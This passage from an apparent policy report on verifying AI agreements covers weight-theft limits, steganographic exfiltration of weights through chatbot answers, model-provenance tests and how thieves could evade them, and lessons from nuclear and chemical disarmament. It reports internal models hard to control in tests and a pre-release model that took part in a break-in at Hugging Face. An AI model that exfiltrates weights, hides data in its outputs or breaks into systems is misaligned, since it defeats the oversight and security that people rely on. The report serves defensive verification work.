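| 10 megabytes per second (MB/s) | 28 hours | 5,000 per second |
| 1 kilobit per second | About 250 years | One every 16 seconds |

The strictest limit would protect the weights very well, but it would suit only a storage vault or a sealed inspection room, because the site could serve almost no users. The looser limits only slow a theft, which helps if somebody notices it before it finishes. A thief using 4% of a 10 MB/s link would have the whole file in a month, and a 4% rise in traffic is easy to miss. Compressing the weights to half their size would halve every time in the table.

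The limit also has to apply to the whole site. Plan A's limit of 10 MB/s applies to each rack, so a hundred racks could send out the whole model in 17 minutes if each sent a different hundredth of the file at that speed.

Large services can't accept a strict limit on outgoing traffic. The 200,000-chip fleet in Cankaya's example answers 17 billion requests a day. At two kilobytes each, the answers come to 34 terabytes, so a stolen one-terabyte model would add only 3% to a day's traffic. The verifier therefore has to check what the traffic contains.

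*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, a 2025 paper, examines the hardest case, in which a thief hides the weights inside ordinary answers to users, a form of steganography. A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random from several plausible choices. Someone who controls the server can use those choices to encode the weights, and the text will still read normally. If each token carried one hidden bit, the fleet's 8.5 trillion tokens a day could carry a terabyte in just under a day. A thief who controlled 1% of the servers would need about three months.

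The recomputation described for working chips offers a defense. If the operator has to fix the random numbers in advance, each request has only one correct answer, so a thief can't hide data in the choice of answer. A verifier who reruns a sample of requests would then notice altered answers. The defense is weaker where reruns can't match the original exactly.

Traffic limits only cover weights sent over monitored cables. A portable drive that writes one gigabyte a second can copy a one-terabyte model in 17 minutes. To prevent this, the developer has to block the ports on its servers, search bags, and require two people to approve any access to the unencrypted file. The verifier can inspect these precautions but can't prove that nobody got around them.

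Insiders can also take material over a long period. CBS News' *Former Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for Chinese firms* reports that Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the indictment, Google discovered the uploads only after learning that he had presented himself as a company's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Ding took documents rather than weights, and the documents would have been small enough to pass even a very strict traffic limit. At one kilobit per second, sending 2,000 pages of plain text would take about half a day.

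The best-documented leaks of weights involved people whom the developer had trusted with a copy. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 an anonymous user published a model called miqu. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. Traffic limits at Meta's or Mistral's own data centers would not have stopped either leak. No theft of a leading model from its developer's own servers appears to have been publicly confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, because a thief would have good reason to keep quiet and the developer might never notice.

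### Testing whether one model descends from another

Mensch settled the question about miqu by admitting where it came from. When the party behind a suspicious model denies the connection, a verifier has to test whether the model descends from the withheld one, because a hash commitment would catch only an exact copy.

If the suspect model is available only over the internet, the verifier has to work from its answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use the fact that a model usually keeps many of its parent's habits after further training. Their test has four steps:

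1. Choose random prompts whose next word is hard to guess, so that unrelated models will often disagree.
2. Send each prompt to the suspect and to the possible parent, and record the first token of each reply.
3. Calculate the share of prompts on which the two models agree.
4. Do the same with several unrelated models, and check whether the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of them.

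Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the suspect model agrees with the withheld model 620 times and with the closest unrelated model 480 times. That gap is about six times the size of a typical random difference, so chance would almost never produce it. Popular models trained on similar data can still agree for innocent reasons, so the result depends on choosing good models for comparison.

*One Token Is Enough*, a 2026 paper, also uses single-token answers to try to identify each model's family, such as GPT or Mistral. Its method was right for 59.5% of models, compared with 18.4% by chance. That could help a verifier decide which suspects to examine first, but it would be poor evidence for an accusation.

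A verifier with both sets of weights can do much better. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compares small samples of the two files along with several statistics about their layers. It cites a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 on one such statistic between Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could rerun it.

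Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, designed a test that is harder to fool. Most current language models consist of blocks that each add a correction to the data passing through them. Part of each block multiplies the data by one matrix, W_in, and later by another, W_out. The test multiplies the two together to get a single square matrix, M. Training gives M a similar diagonal pattern in unrelated models, so the test subtracts that shared part:

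**R = M − (tr(M) / d) × I**

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The test compares R between corresponding blocks of the two models and averages the results. Descendants score near 1 and unrelated models near 0. A thief can disguise stolen weights by reordering the units inside a block, which changes W_in and W_out but not what the model does. The test still works because the two changes cancel when the matrices are multiplied.

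| Test | What the verifier needs | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| *One Token Is Enough* | The suspect's answers and a library of known models' answers | Right family for 59.5% of 163 models |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from the suspect, the possible parent and unrelated models | 90–95% of flagged models were descendants; the test found 80–90% of all descendants |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of both sets of weights | Right parent for 13 of 13 models; no false alarms in 107 comparisons |
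| Thakur and Khoury | Both full sets of weights, with matching layers | On two benchmarks, all 51 descendants scored above all 46 other models |

These results come from small models or small samples. Nikolić and colleagues tested models of up to 4 billion parameters, and the language models in Thakur and Khoury's main benchmark had only about 30 million. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false alarms in 107 comparisons, but a test that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated models would have a 34% chance of the same result. If a verifier used such a test on 1,000 models, one of them stolen, the test would flag about ten unrelated models along with the stolen one.

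A determined thief can also evade the tests. Nikolić and colleagues did not test their method against someone trying to hide a model's origin. Bin Adil and Aamir report that their tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded its parent model from 32 layers to 48. They also warn that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had believed robust.

Neither weight test can detect distillation, which means training a new model to imitate another model's answers. This limit comes more from what the declaration covers than from a flaw in the tests, since a distilled model contains none of the original weights. A rival could reproduce much of a model's ability this way while the developer's claim to have kept the weights from others remained true.

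Comparing a model with a withheld one is also difficult because the developer has to supply something to compare. Handing over the weights would defeat the purpose of withholding them. But the fingerprint that Bin Adil and Aamir store for each model is only about 1.5 megabytes, far too small to rebuild the model from. A developer could deposit one when it makes its declaration, and an auditor could confirm that it came from the real weights. An early deposit would also help show which model came first, since Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions and so doesn't distinguish parent from child.

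All of these tests require a suspect model to examine, so they would not detect a theft by a state that ran the stolen model only inside its own laboratories.

### Whether there is another model

A developer can truthfully declare that it has withheld one model while saying nothing about a better one. Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. If the companies did that, outsiders could learn less and less from the public models about what the companies had.

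Outsiders have sometimes learned about unreleased models by accident. In March 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) revealed one after a data leak, and Anthropic confirmed that early customers were already testing it. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning* attributes the leak to a default setting in the company's content management system that had left nearly 3,000 internal documents public. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a pre-release model more capable than its GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in a break-in at the AI hosting company Hugging Face during a test, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Neither company necessarily had a duty to disclose its model, but a verifier can't rely on leaks and security incidents to find models missing from a declaration.

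Compute records are the best place to start, at least for large models. A fleet of 200,000 H100s has 144 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month. At a third of the chips' rated speed, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 84 million chip-hours, or 58% of the month's total. An operator could hardly hide that from an auditor who could read the job log and test its entries. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take under 2%, which the operator could pass off as failed jobs and small experiments. A developer could also create a new model with little compute by training an existing one further.

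Several other records could reveal a model that is missing from the declaration:

- Storage inventories list the files that hold weights, and a training run usually leaves many checkpoints.
- Internal test results and safety reviews often refer to a model by a code name before it has a public one.
- Logs of staff use show which models employees rely on, and heavy use also takes up chips.
- Contractors who grade a model's answers, early customers and government testers keep records outside the company.

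Outside records are the hardest to falsify but the easiest to avoid creating, because a company that wanted to hide a model could test it only with its own staff. In that case the verifier would depend largely on interviews and whistleblowers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the developers write those summaries themselves.

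The declaration also has to define what counts as a separate model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model but had different safeguards and users, so a developer could reasonably count them as one model or two. A single training run can produce hundreds of checkpoints, and customers may have their own versions. The simplest rule is probably to register every large training run, list the models that came from it, and record a hash of each weights file the developer puts into use.

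With that register, the network taps and reruns proposed for working chips could expose an undeclared model even if no one knew to look for it, but only when it runs on chips that the verifier monitors. A developer could still keep an unlisted one-terabyte model on a disk, or run it on sixteen H100s in an unregistered room.

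## False and disputed declarations in nuclear and chemical disarmament

In five cases of nuclear and chemical disarmament, enough has become public to compare a government's declarations with the facts. North Korea and Syria declared less than they had. South Africa secretly built and dismantled nuclear bombs, then convinced inspectors that it had none left. Iraq lied for years, and few governments believed its later declarations, which were close to the truth. Russia destroyed its entire declared chemical stockpile in front of inspectors, but five months later two people in an English city were poisoned with a nerve agent it had never declared.

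*The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from the US government laboratory PNNL, describes how the Iraqi, South African and North Korean cases led to the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a state gives IAEA inspectors wider access.

### How nuclear inspectors test a declaration

A state that accepts full IAEA inspection starts with an initial report, which lists its nuclear material and installations. After that, each plant keeps accounts of its material, and inspectors check them by measuring what is there:

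**material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock**

The difference between the plutonium in a plant's records and the plutonium it measures is almost never exactly zero, because nobody can perfectly measure the plutonium in a tank of acid. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it to within half a percent has an uncertainty of 40 kilograms, five times the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. Chips are easier to account for in this respect because they can be counted individually.

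Accounts cover only recorded material, so inspectors take environmental samples to look for the rest. An inspector wipes a wall, pipe or bench with a small cotton cloth, and a laboratory examines the dust. Plants that handle uranium or plutonium release tiny particles that are very hard to clean away, and a laboratory can analyze a particle a thousandth of a millimeter across. The mix of isotopes (forms of an element with different atomic weights) can show whether somebody enriched uranium to weapons grade, or roughly when they separated plutonium. FDD's *Perspectives on the DPRK* (2019), a set of slides from an American think tank, lists environmental sampling among the cornerstones of IAEA verification, along with accountancy, satellite images, remote monitoring and access to sites. The IAEA made sampling routine in the second half of the 1990s, after using it in Iraq and North Korea.

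### North Korea: 90 grams of plutonium

North Korea submitted its initial report on May 4, 1992. According to the IAEA (1993), the report listed a nearly finished plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory, built for reprocessing, which means dissolving used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium. The government said workers had reprocessed some damaged fuel rods there in 1990 and obtained about 90 grams of plutonium. The reactor that supplied the rods could make that much in about four days at full power.

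Inspectors took samples of the declared plutonium and of the liquid waste that, according to North Korea, came from the same batch. One test used a natural clock. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium-241 every 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the clock starts again at zero. After *t* years,

**americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1**

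If all the plutonium had come from one operation in 1990, samples analyzed in 1992 should have given a ratio of about 10%. Plutonium separated in 1989 would have given about 16%, and plutonium separated in 1991 about 5%. The results pointed to separations in all three years.

The waste also contradicted the declaration. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should contain the same mix of plutonium isotopes, but North Korea's didn't match. The most likely explanation was that it had more plutonium and more waste than it had shown the inspectors.

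The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* reports that inspectors asked to see two further sites that appeared to store nuclear waste, and that North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency's head, Hans Blix, invoked a special inspection, a procedure for visiting places outside the declaration. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal in June. It never admitted the discrepancy, and in a memorandum to the treaty's members it called it "a deliberate fabrication by the IAEA secretariat" (DPRK, 1995).

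The samples showed that the declaration was false but not by how much. According to a history on a UN website, the undeclared plutonium could have amounted to grams or kilograms, and only a more intrusive investigation could settle which. Inspectors could have measured the reactor's fuel rods, whose composition would have shown how long each had been in the core and so whether North Korea had replaced the fuel earlier. But in the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 rods without letting inspectors track their positions, which destroyed that evidence. A deal with the United States that October froze the reactor and postponed the question of past plutonium production. The special inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

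### South Africa: bombs that no longer existed

In 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered South Africa's nuclear weapons program closed. Workers melted down the highly enriched uranium from the bombs, and officials later shredded the design documents, with no foreign inspectors present. In 1991 South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and submitted an initial report that listed its nuclear material but did not mention the bombs. The report had to cover the material South Africa held, but did not have to explain how the country had used it.

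Many governments suspected a weapons program because South Africa had been running an enrichment plant without inspection since the 1970s, so IAEA members asked the agency to check whether South Africa's report was complete. In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that anything was missing. On March 24, 1993, President de Klerk told Parliament that South Africa had built and dismantled a "limited nuclear deterrent".

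According to the inspectors' account, *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995), the announcement complicated their mission. The agency had to add nuclear weapons specialists to the team and widen its task to include the weapons program.

The team needed to know how much weapons-grade uranium the enrichment plant could have made, so that it could compare that figure with the uranium South Africa now presented. Uranium-235, the useful isotope, makes up 0.711% of natural uranium. All of it that enters a plant must leave either in the product or in the waste, so

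**product = feed × (0.711 − w) / (p − w)**

where *p* is the percentage of uranium-235 in the product and *w* the percentage left in the waste. Suppose a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium and produced 90% enriched material. If the waste contained 0.40%, the product was 347 kilograms. If the waste contained 0.35%, the product was 403 kilograms. The difference is about what South Africa used in one bomb, so a small error in the average for the waste could hide a weapon. The plant's operating records were valuable because they let inspectors check its performance period by period.

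South Africa also invited the agency to every site connected with the former program, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), a study of lessons from South Africa, Iraq and Libya. South African History Online reports that the destruction of program records had made a simple accounting impossible, so officials handed over thousands of pages to help reconstruct how much material the country had produced. In August 1994 the agency confirmed that South Africa had dismantled six complete weapons and an unfinished seventh.

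Nobody could rule out an error of a few kilograms in such an account. But South Africa had little reason left to hide anything, and most of the evidence still existed because the uranium from the bombs was in storage, where inspectors could weigh it.

### Iraq: weapons destroyed without witnesses

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and its longer-range missiles. In April Iraq admitted having some chemical weapons and missiles but denied having any biological or nuclear weapons program. In June, inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks removing uranium enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program in July.

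That summer Iraq also secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had left out of its declaration. It told the inspectors in 1992, but had kept few records that could prove how much it had destroyed. It denied having made biological weapons until 1995. By then inspectors had learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use, and they had good reason to doubt anything Iraq told them without evidence.

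Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002 under a new UN body, UNMOVIC, led by Blix. The Security Council had demanded a full declaration of Iraq's weapons programs, and Iraq submitted its response on December 7. With supporting documents, it ran to more than 12,000 pages (UNMOVIC, 2003). Blix gave a preliminary assessment twelve days later in his *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq* (2002). Most of his questions came from a lack of supporting evidence, but in a few cases the UN appeared to have evidence that contradicted the declaration.

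The best-known gap in Iraq's declarations concerned chemical bombs. In 1998 an inspector found an Iraqi air force document indicating that Iraq dropped about 13,000 of them during its war with Iran in the 1980s, but Iraq had declared using 19,500. The 6,500 bombs unaccounted for would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, warned the Security Council not to conclude that the agent still existed, but he couldn't rule it out.

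By January 2003, access was no longer the problem. Blix reported that month that inspectors had been able to enter every site they wanted to see, promptly in all but one case, but he added, "It is not enough to open doors" (UN News, *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'*, 2003). *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, a chapter of Britain's later inquiry into the war, lists three questions he put to the Council: how much undeclared material from before 1991 remained, what Iraq had made or bought since the inspectors left in 1998, and how to prevent it from making or buying more. Site visits could answer the first two only if inspectors found something.

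Iraq did try to establish what it had destroyed in 1991. Documents were lacking, so UNMOVIC's inspectors wanted to interview people who had taken part in the destruction, and Iraq gave them names. It also dug up a disposal site again, and by early March it had recovered eight complete bombs and many fragments. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles and that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. In its view, Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to believe that he might still have some.

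Even then, Iraq's account of its weapons wasn't quite complete. Between 2004 and 2011, American troops found roughly 5,000 chemical shells, rockets and bombs, all made before 1991 and many of them corroded. Iraq had probably lost track of these scattered remnants, which injured some of the soldiers who handled them.

While Iraq was digging up fragments, inspectors watched it destroy about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and nobody has disputed their destruction since.

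### Syria: a false declaration that lasted eleven years

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, removed the declared chemicals in 2014, and they were destroyed abroad. As the blog Al-Bab (2025) points out, the OPCW had certified only the destruction of what Syria declared. Supporters of the government nevertheless claimed on social media that the country had no chemical weapons left.

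The agency's staff doubted the list from the start. Some of their samples contained nerve agents that Syria had not declared at those places, and Syria kept changing its explanations. By 2026 they had recorded 26 issues and resolved only seven. In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the rest of its weapons and resolve every issue. Syria did neither, and in 2021 the treaty's members suspended its voting rights.

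None of this produced the missing weapons, which began to appear after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government decided to help. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that by May inspectors had interviewed former weapons experts, scanned boxes of documents and sampled buried barrels that still contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. That month they found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta, according to the UN's summary of a Security Council meeting in June.

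| | What Syria declared under Assad | What has come out since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | About 1,300 tonnes, all destroyed | A further ingredient for nerve agents; agent in buried barrels |
| Production facilities | 27, all destroyed | One more, declared in June 2026 |
| Munitions | Destroyed along with the rest of the declared stock | Dozens found in May 2026; 42 aerial bombs destroyed in August |
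| Locations | 26 | More than 100 others that may have been involved |

In June the new government corrected the declaration it had inherited. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July and verified the destruction of the 42 bombs in August, the first such destruction since 2014, the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council (UN Security Council, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). Syria had handed over more than 100,000 documents by October, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, although its foreign minister said the Assad government had hidden or destroyed other records. In early November inspectors found what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, the OPCW's new head said in a speech reported in Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted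 regime* (2026).

The work remains slow even with a willing government. Syria counted 32 visits to suspected sites between March 2025 and June 2026, though safety concerns kept inspectors away for several weeks of that period. At that rate, visiting a hundred locations once each would take almost four years. Finding undeclared items also doesn't secure them. Inspectors received a report of 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo, but the cylinders then disappeared. The Syrian army is investigating.

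### Russia: the declared stock and the perfume bottle

Russia declared the largest chemical arsenal in the world and destroyed it under inspection over about fifteen years. On September 27, 2017, the OPCW (2017) announced the full destruction of the 39,967 metric tons "possessed by the Russian Federation". Another OPCW notice from that time refers more carefully to the elimination of Russia's "declared" program, which is all the inspectors had confirmed.

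On March 4, 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury; both survived. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed, and laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the identification in April. In July, Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed Russia, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin had authorized the attack. Russia denies involvement and says it never had a Novichok program.

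If the bottle held five grams, that was about one eight-billionth of the stock Russia had destroyed. No inspection of a large arsenal could rule out a quantity that small. The OPCW's laboratories found almost no impurities, which chemists would use to tell where and how a batch was made. So outsiders cannot say with confidence whether the poison came from an old, undeclared stock or was made recently in a laboratory.

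Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet program, revealed the Novichok agents in the Russian press in 1992 and went to jail for a time. Russia still left them out of its later declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but its lists of named chemicals did not include the Novichoks until members added them after the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. An AI agreement that listed chips by model name would have a similar gap whenever a manufacturer released a new one. The treaty also lets any member demand a challenge inspection, but none had done so by 2018, and Britain did not request one after the poisoning.

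### Why South Africa could prove its case

| Case | Evidence the government did not control | The government's records | Access for inspectors | How long the doubt lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Samples of plutonium and waste | Reactor history lost in 1994 | Refused at two sites | Since 1992 |
| South Africa | The uranium itself, once in storage | Operating records kept, weapons files shredded | Every site | Under three years |
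| Iraq | Suppliers' sales records | Few for the destruction of 1991 | Obstructed in the 1990s, open in 2002–03 | 13 years |
| Syria | Samples from declared sites | Hidden or destroyed under Assad | Restricted until 2024, open since | Since 2014 |
| Russia | A chemist's disclosures, then samples from Salisbury | Silent on the Novichoks | Declared sites only | Since 2018 |

South Africa and Iraq both destroyed weapons in secret, had few records of doing so and admitted it later. The most important differences were that South Africa kept the uranium from its weapons and volunteered its admission. Iraq blew up its bombs and poured out their contents, so there was little left to measure by 2003, and it had usually confessed only after inspectors caught it.

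Access alone did not settle any of the five cases. Iraq gave inspectors almost everything they asked for in 2003, but free entry to buildings could not replace evidence that no longer existed. Access helped much more in Syria because inspectors also had documents and access to the people who had run the program.

These differences matter for AI because a verifier can ask whether each declaration will look more like South Africa's or Iraq's.

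### Chips

Inspectors can count chips kept in a sealed hall, as they could South Africa's uranium, and a chip can't be in two places at once. A developer that has moved its chips to a monitored facility can show them to an inspector years later. If it has shredded them with no inspector present, it will struggle to prove it, as Iraq did with the weapons it destroyed in secret.

Chipmakers' records are a good equivalent of the suppliers' records that exposed Iraq's biological program. They are more precise because chips, unlike growth medium, have serial numbers.

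Environmental sampling is poorly suited to verifying AI compute because chips leave no particles that show what they computed. Power sensors and network taps can substitute for sampling only if the verifier installs them before the computation takes place.

A small undeclared stock of chips is usually less dangerous than a small undeclared stock of nerve agent. Five grams of a Novichok can kill many people, while five chips can do very little, because a cluster's power grows with its size. This is the best reason to think that chip declarations can work even if they are slightly incomplete.

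### Weights

A plant's operating history can show the most it could have produced, and a verifier could try the same with models. Ten thousand H100s running for a year at a third of their rated speed perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for some 31 training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's. If the developer declares three models of that size, the verifier has to find out what the chips were used for during the other nine-tenths of their time. South Africa's enrichment plant did only one job, so its maximum output was informative. A cluster also serves users and runs experiments, so its maximum is far above even an honest total, and the verifier needs a job log that accounts for the difference.

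That calculation can set an upper limit on how many large models a developer trained, but not on how many copies of each one exist. The comparison with uranium does not hold here, because a developer can put a model's weights in storage and keep a copy, which South Africa could not do with its uranium.

One surviving copy of a model is more like the perfume bottle of nerve agent than a hidden chip, because a tiny remnant is enough to do harm. Unlike nerve agent, the copy can also be used repeatedly without running out. Verifiers would have one advantage over the chemists in Salisbury. If a deleted model seemed to reappear, and they could compare the suspect's weights with a fingerprint of the original, they could probably tell a surviving copy from a model retrained from scratch.

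Weights sometimes contain evidence that their owner never meant to leave. DePue found that DeepSeek's published models match particular Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek probably did not know that the starting weights would show which hardware had produced them. The finding is similar to the swabs in North Korea, except that North Korea could not stop americium from forming, while a developer that has read DePue's analysis can generate its starting weights on a permitted chip or decline to publish its models.

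Files contain nothing that decays at a known rate, and their dates are easy to change. Overwritten memory keeps no residue like the one in Syria's buried barrels. A hash commitment is the nearest substitute for americium dating, but it can date a file only if the developer deposited the hash at the time.

A developer that becomes alarmed by one of its models and erases it without witnesses or records will later have only its word to offer, just as Cambridge Analytica had only its certificates of deletion. Iraq could at least dig up bomb casings to support its claim that it had destroyed weapons. Fragments of a shredded drive may show which drive it was, but not what was stored on it. The developer would do better to take the model out of service, lock up the drives and call in a witness before erasing anything.

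## Deciding what a mismatch means

A failed check shows that a measurement and a declaration disagree, but not why. Suppose a verifier reruns a sampled chatbot request and gets a different answer from the one on record. The operator may have run an undeclared model. But it may also have logged the wrong software version, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in a chip's memory, or the verifier's own software may have misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. The checks deter cheaters less if they can pass off failures as malfunctions. But if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating, the agreement will quickly collapse.

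An operator that can't produce the data behind a recorded hash has little excuse, because it was responsible for keeping that data. For less clear failures, Cankaya calls for an investigation but doesn't specify how to conduct it, because that is partly a political question.

### False alarms

Even a very reliable test produces false alarms if the verifier runs it often enough. Suppose a verifier audits 10,000 workloads a day with a test that wrongly fails one honest workload in a million. In a year it would run 3.65 million audits and get three or four false alarms. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of workloads a day, and at one million a day the same test would produce about one false alarm a day.

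The two sides also need to know the false-alarm rate before they rely on it. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million, they would need to run about three million audits of work known to be honest and get no false alarms. At 10,000 audits a day, that would take 300 days.

A few false alarms a year would do little to hide steady cheating. If 0.03% of an operator's requests were forbidden work, 10,000 random audits a day would produce about three alarms every day. To cause only four alarms a year, the operator would have to limit forbidden work to about one request in a million. Blaming a malfunction is more useful to an operator that cheats once, in a single large job.

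Cruder evidence, such as unusual power use, is much weaker. Suppose, again as an illustration, that 5% of sites are in breach, and that a power alarm goes off at 90% of those sites and 20% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 sites, the alarm goes off at 45 of the 50 in breach and 190 of the 950 honest ones. An alarm therefore raises the chance of a breach from 5% to about 19% (45 in 235).

In this example, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching more breaches. A test that caught every breach would raise the chance that an alarm reflects a breach from 19% to only 21%, while cutting false alarms from 20% to 1% would raise it to 83%. A second alarm from a test with the same error rates would raise the chance to 52%, and a third would raise it to 83%. This holds only if the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons, so repeated readings from one faulty sensor would add no evidence.

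Designers of arms control inspections also rely on second tests. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) proposes using spacecraft to check satellites for hidden nuclear warheads. The proposal would accept a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or at most about ten false alarms, and resolve each one by moving closer or using a stronger dose of radiation.

### An order for the investigation

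Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on a procedure that always ends by attributing a failure to either error or malice. No AI agreement has such a procedure yet. Combining the measures that Baker and colleagues suggest with those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a sequence that starts with the cheapest and least hostile steps:

1. The verifier repeats the test on different hardware. This rules out one-off faults such as a flipped bit, but a software bug may give the same wrong answer again. The operator can block the repeat only by withholding the original data.
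2. The verifier asks for an explanation and supporting records, which may show an innocent cause, such as a chip that staff replaced in the middle of a job. Under the draft treaty, the accused state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain within five days, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It can still stall or send false records.
3. The verifier interviews staff, who may know whether somebody changed a setting on purpose. An employer can discourage them from talking, and a government can do so more forcefully. The draft lets a researcher's home state oversee some interviews, which could make honest answers less likely.
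4. A third party recomputes the work with its own equipment and software, which helps show whether the fault lies with the verifier. The operator has to let the third party's computers process its weights and data, so it can refuse, and either side can reject the candidate.
5. Inspectors visit at short notice to see whether the taps are correctly connected and whether the site has undeclared chips. Under the draft, the United States or China could veto the visit.
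6. The verifier refers the case to a political body, which can impose consequences. The draft's Executive Council could demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend forcible action. Its first two members are the countries most likely to be accused.

Baker and colleagues also suggest measures that a verifier can use at several points in this sequence. The verifier can sample more chips, workloads or employees at the suspect site. The IAEA similarly responds to some ambiguous findings by remeasuring a plant's entire stock, which is slow and costly and so gives operators a reason to keep good records. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation.

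A permanent commission of experts from both sides could handle the early steps. Baker and colleagues cite arms control research that found such commissions help clear up misunderstandings and technical violations promptly. For example, the experts could agree that a network tap was faulty without either government having to accuse the other.

### Refusal and the standard of proof

Treaties can reduce the benefit of refusing an inspection by making refusal count against the party that refuses. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume that a state that won't cooperate is hiding a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a breach. The verifier would then need to prove only that the party had refused. Inspectors could still be denied access, as they were in North Korea in 1993.

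Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no single state can veto a challenge inspection, which makes refusal harder. Scher and colleagues add that the Convention's Executive Council can recommend sanctions and take serious cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. But the United States, China and Russia can each veto Security Council action, so it is a weak last resort against any of them.

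The draft treaty has a stronger rule, which requires operators to switch off chips the technical body can't verify. This gives operators a reason to help resolve the doubt, because they can't use the chips in the meantime. The rule would be harsh on an honest operator with faulty equipment, so the error rate needs to be known beforehand.

For a US-China agreement on declaring large training runs, War on the Rocks recommends deciding in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. How sure the verifier must be before acting should probably depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a real breach would be nine times as bad as an unnecessary inspection, an inspection is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach exceeds 10%, so the 19% in the illustration would be enough. If wrongly ending the agreement would be as bad as missing a breach, the verifier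 should be more than 50% sure of a breach before ending it.

A party might also commit a series of small violations, each too ambiguous to punish. Baker and colleagues suggest applying part of a penalty, or applying the full penalty with some probability, so that doubtful cases still have consequences.

### Making cheating unattractive

Checks can deter cheating without catching all of it. Cankaya borrows a condition from cryptographers who study adversaries that want to stay hidden. Cheating is unattractive if

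**chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating**

A $1 million fine would not deter a company that expected to gain $100 million from a forbidden training run, even if detection were certain. With a $500 million penalty, a detection chance above 20% would be enough to deter it.

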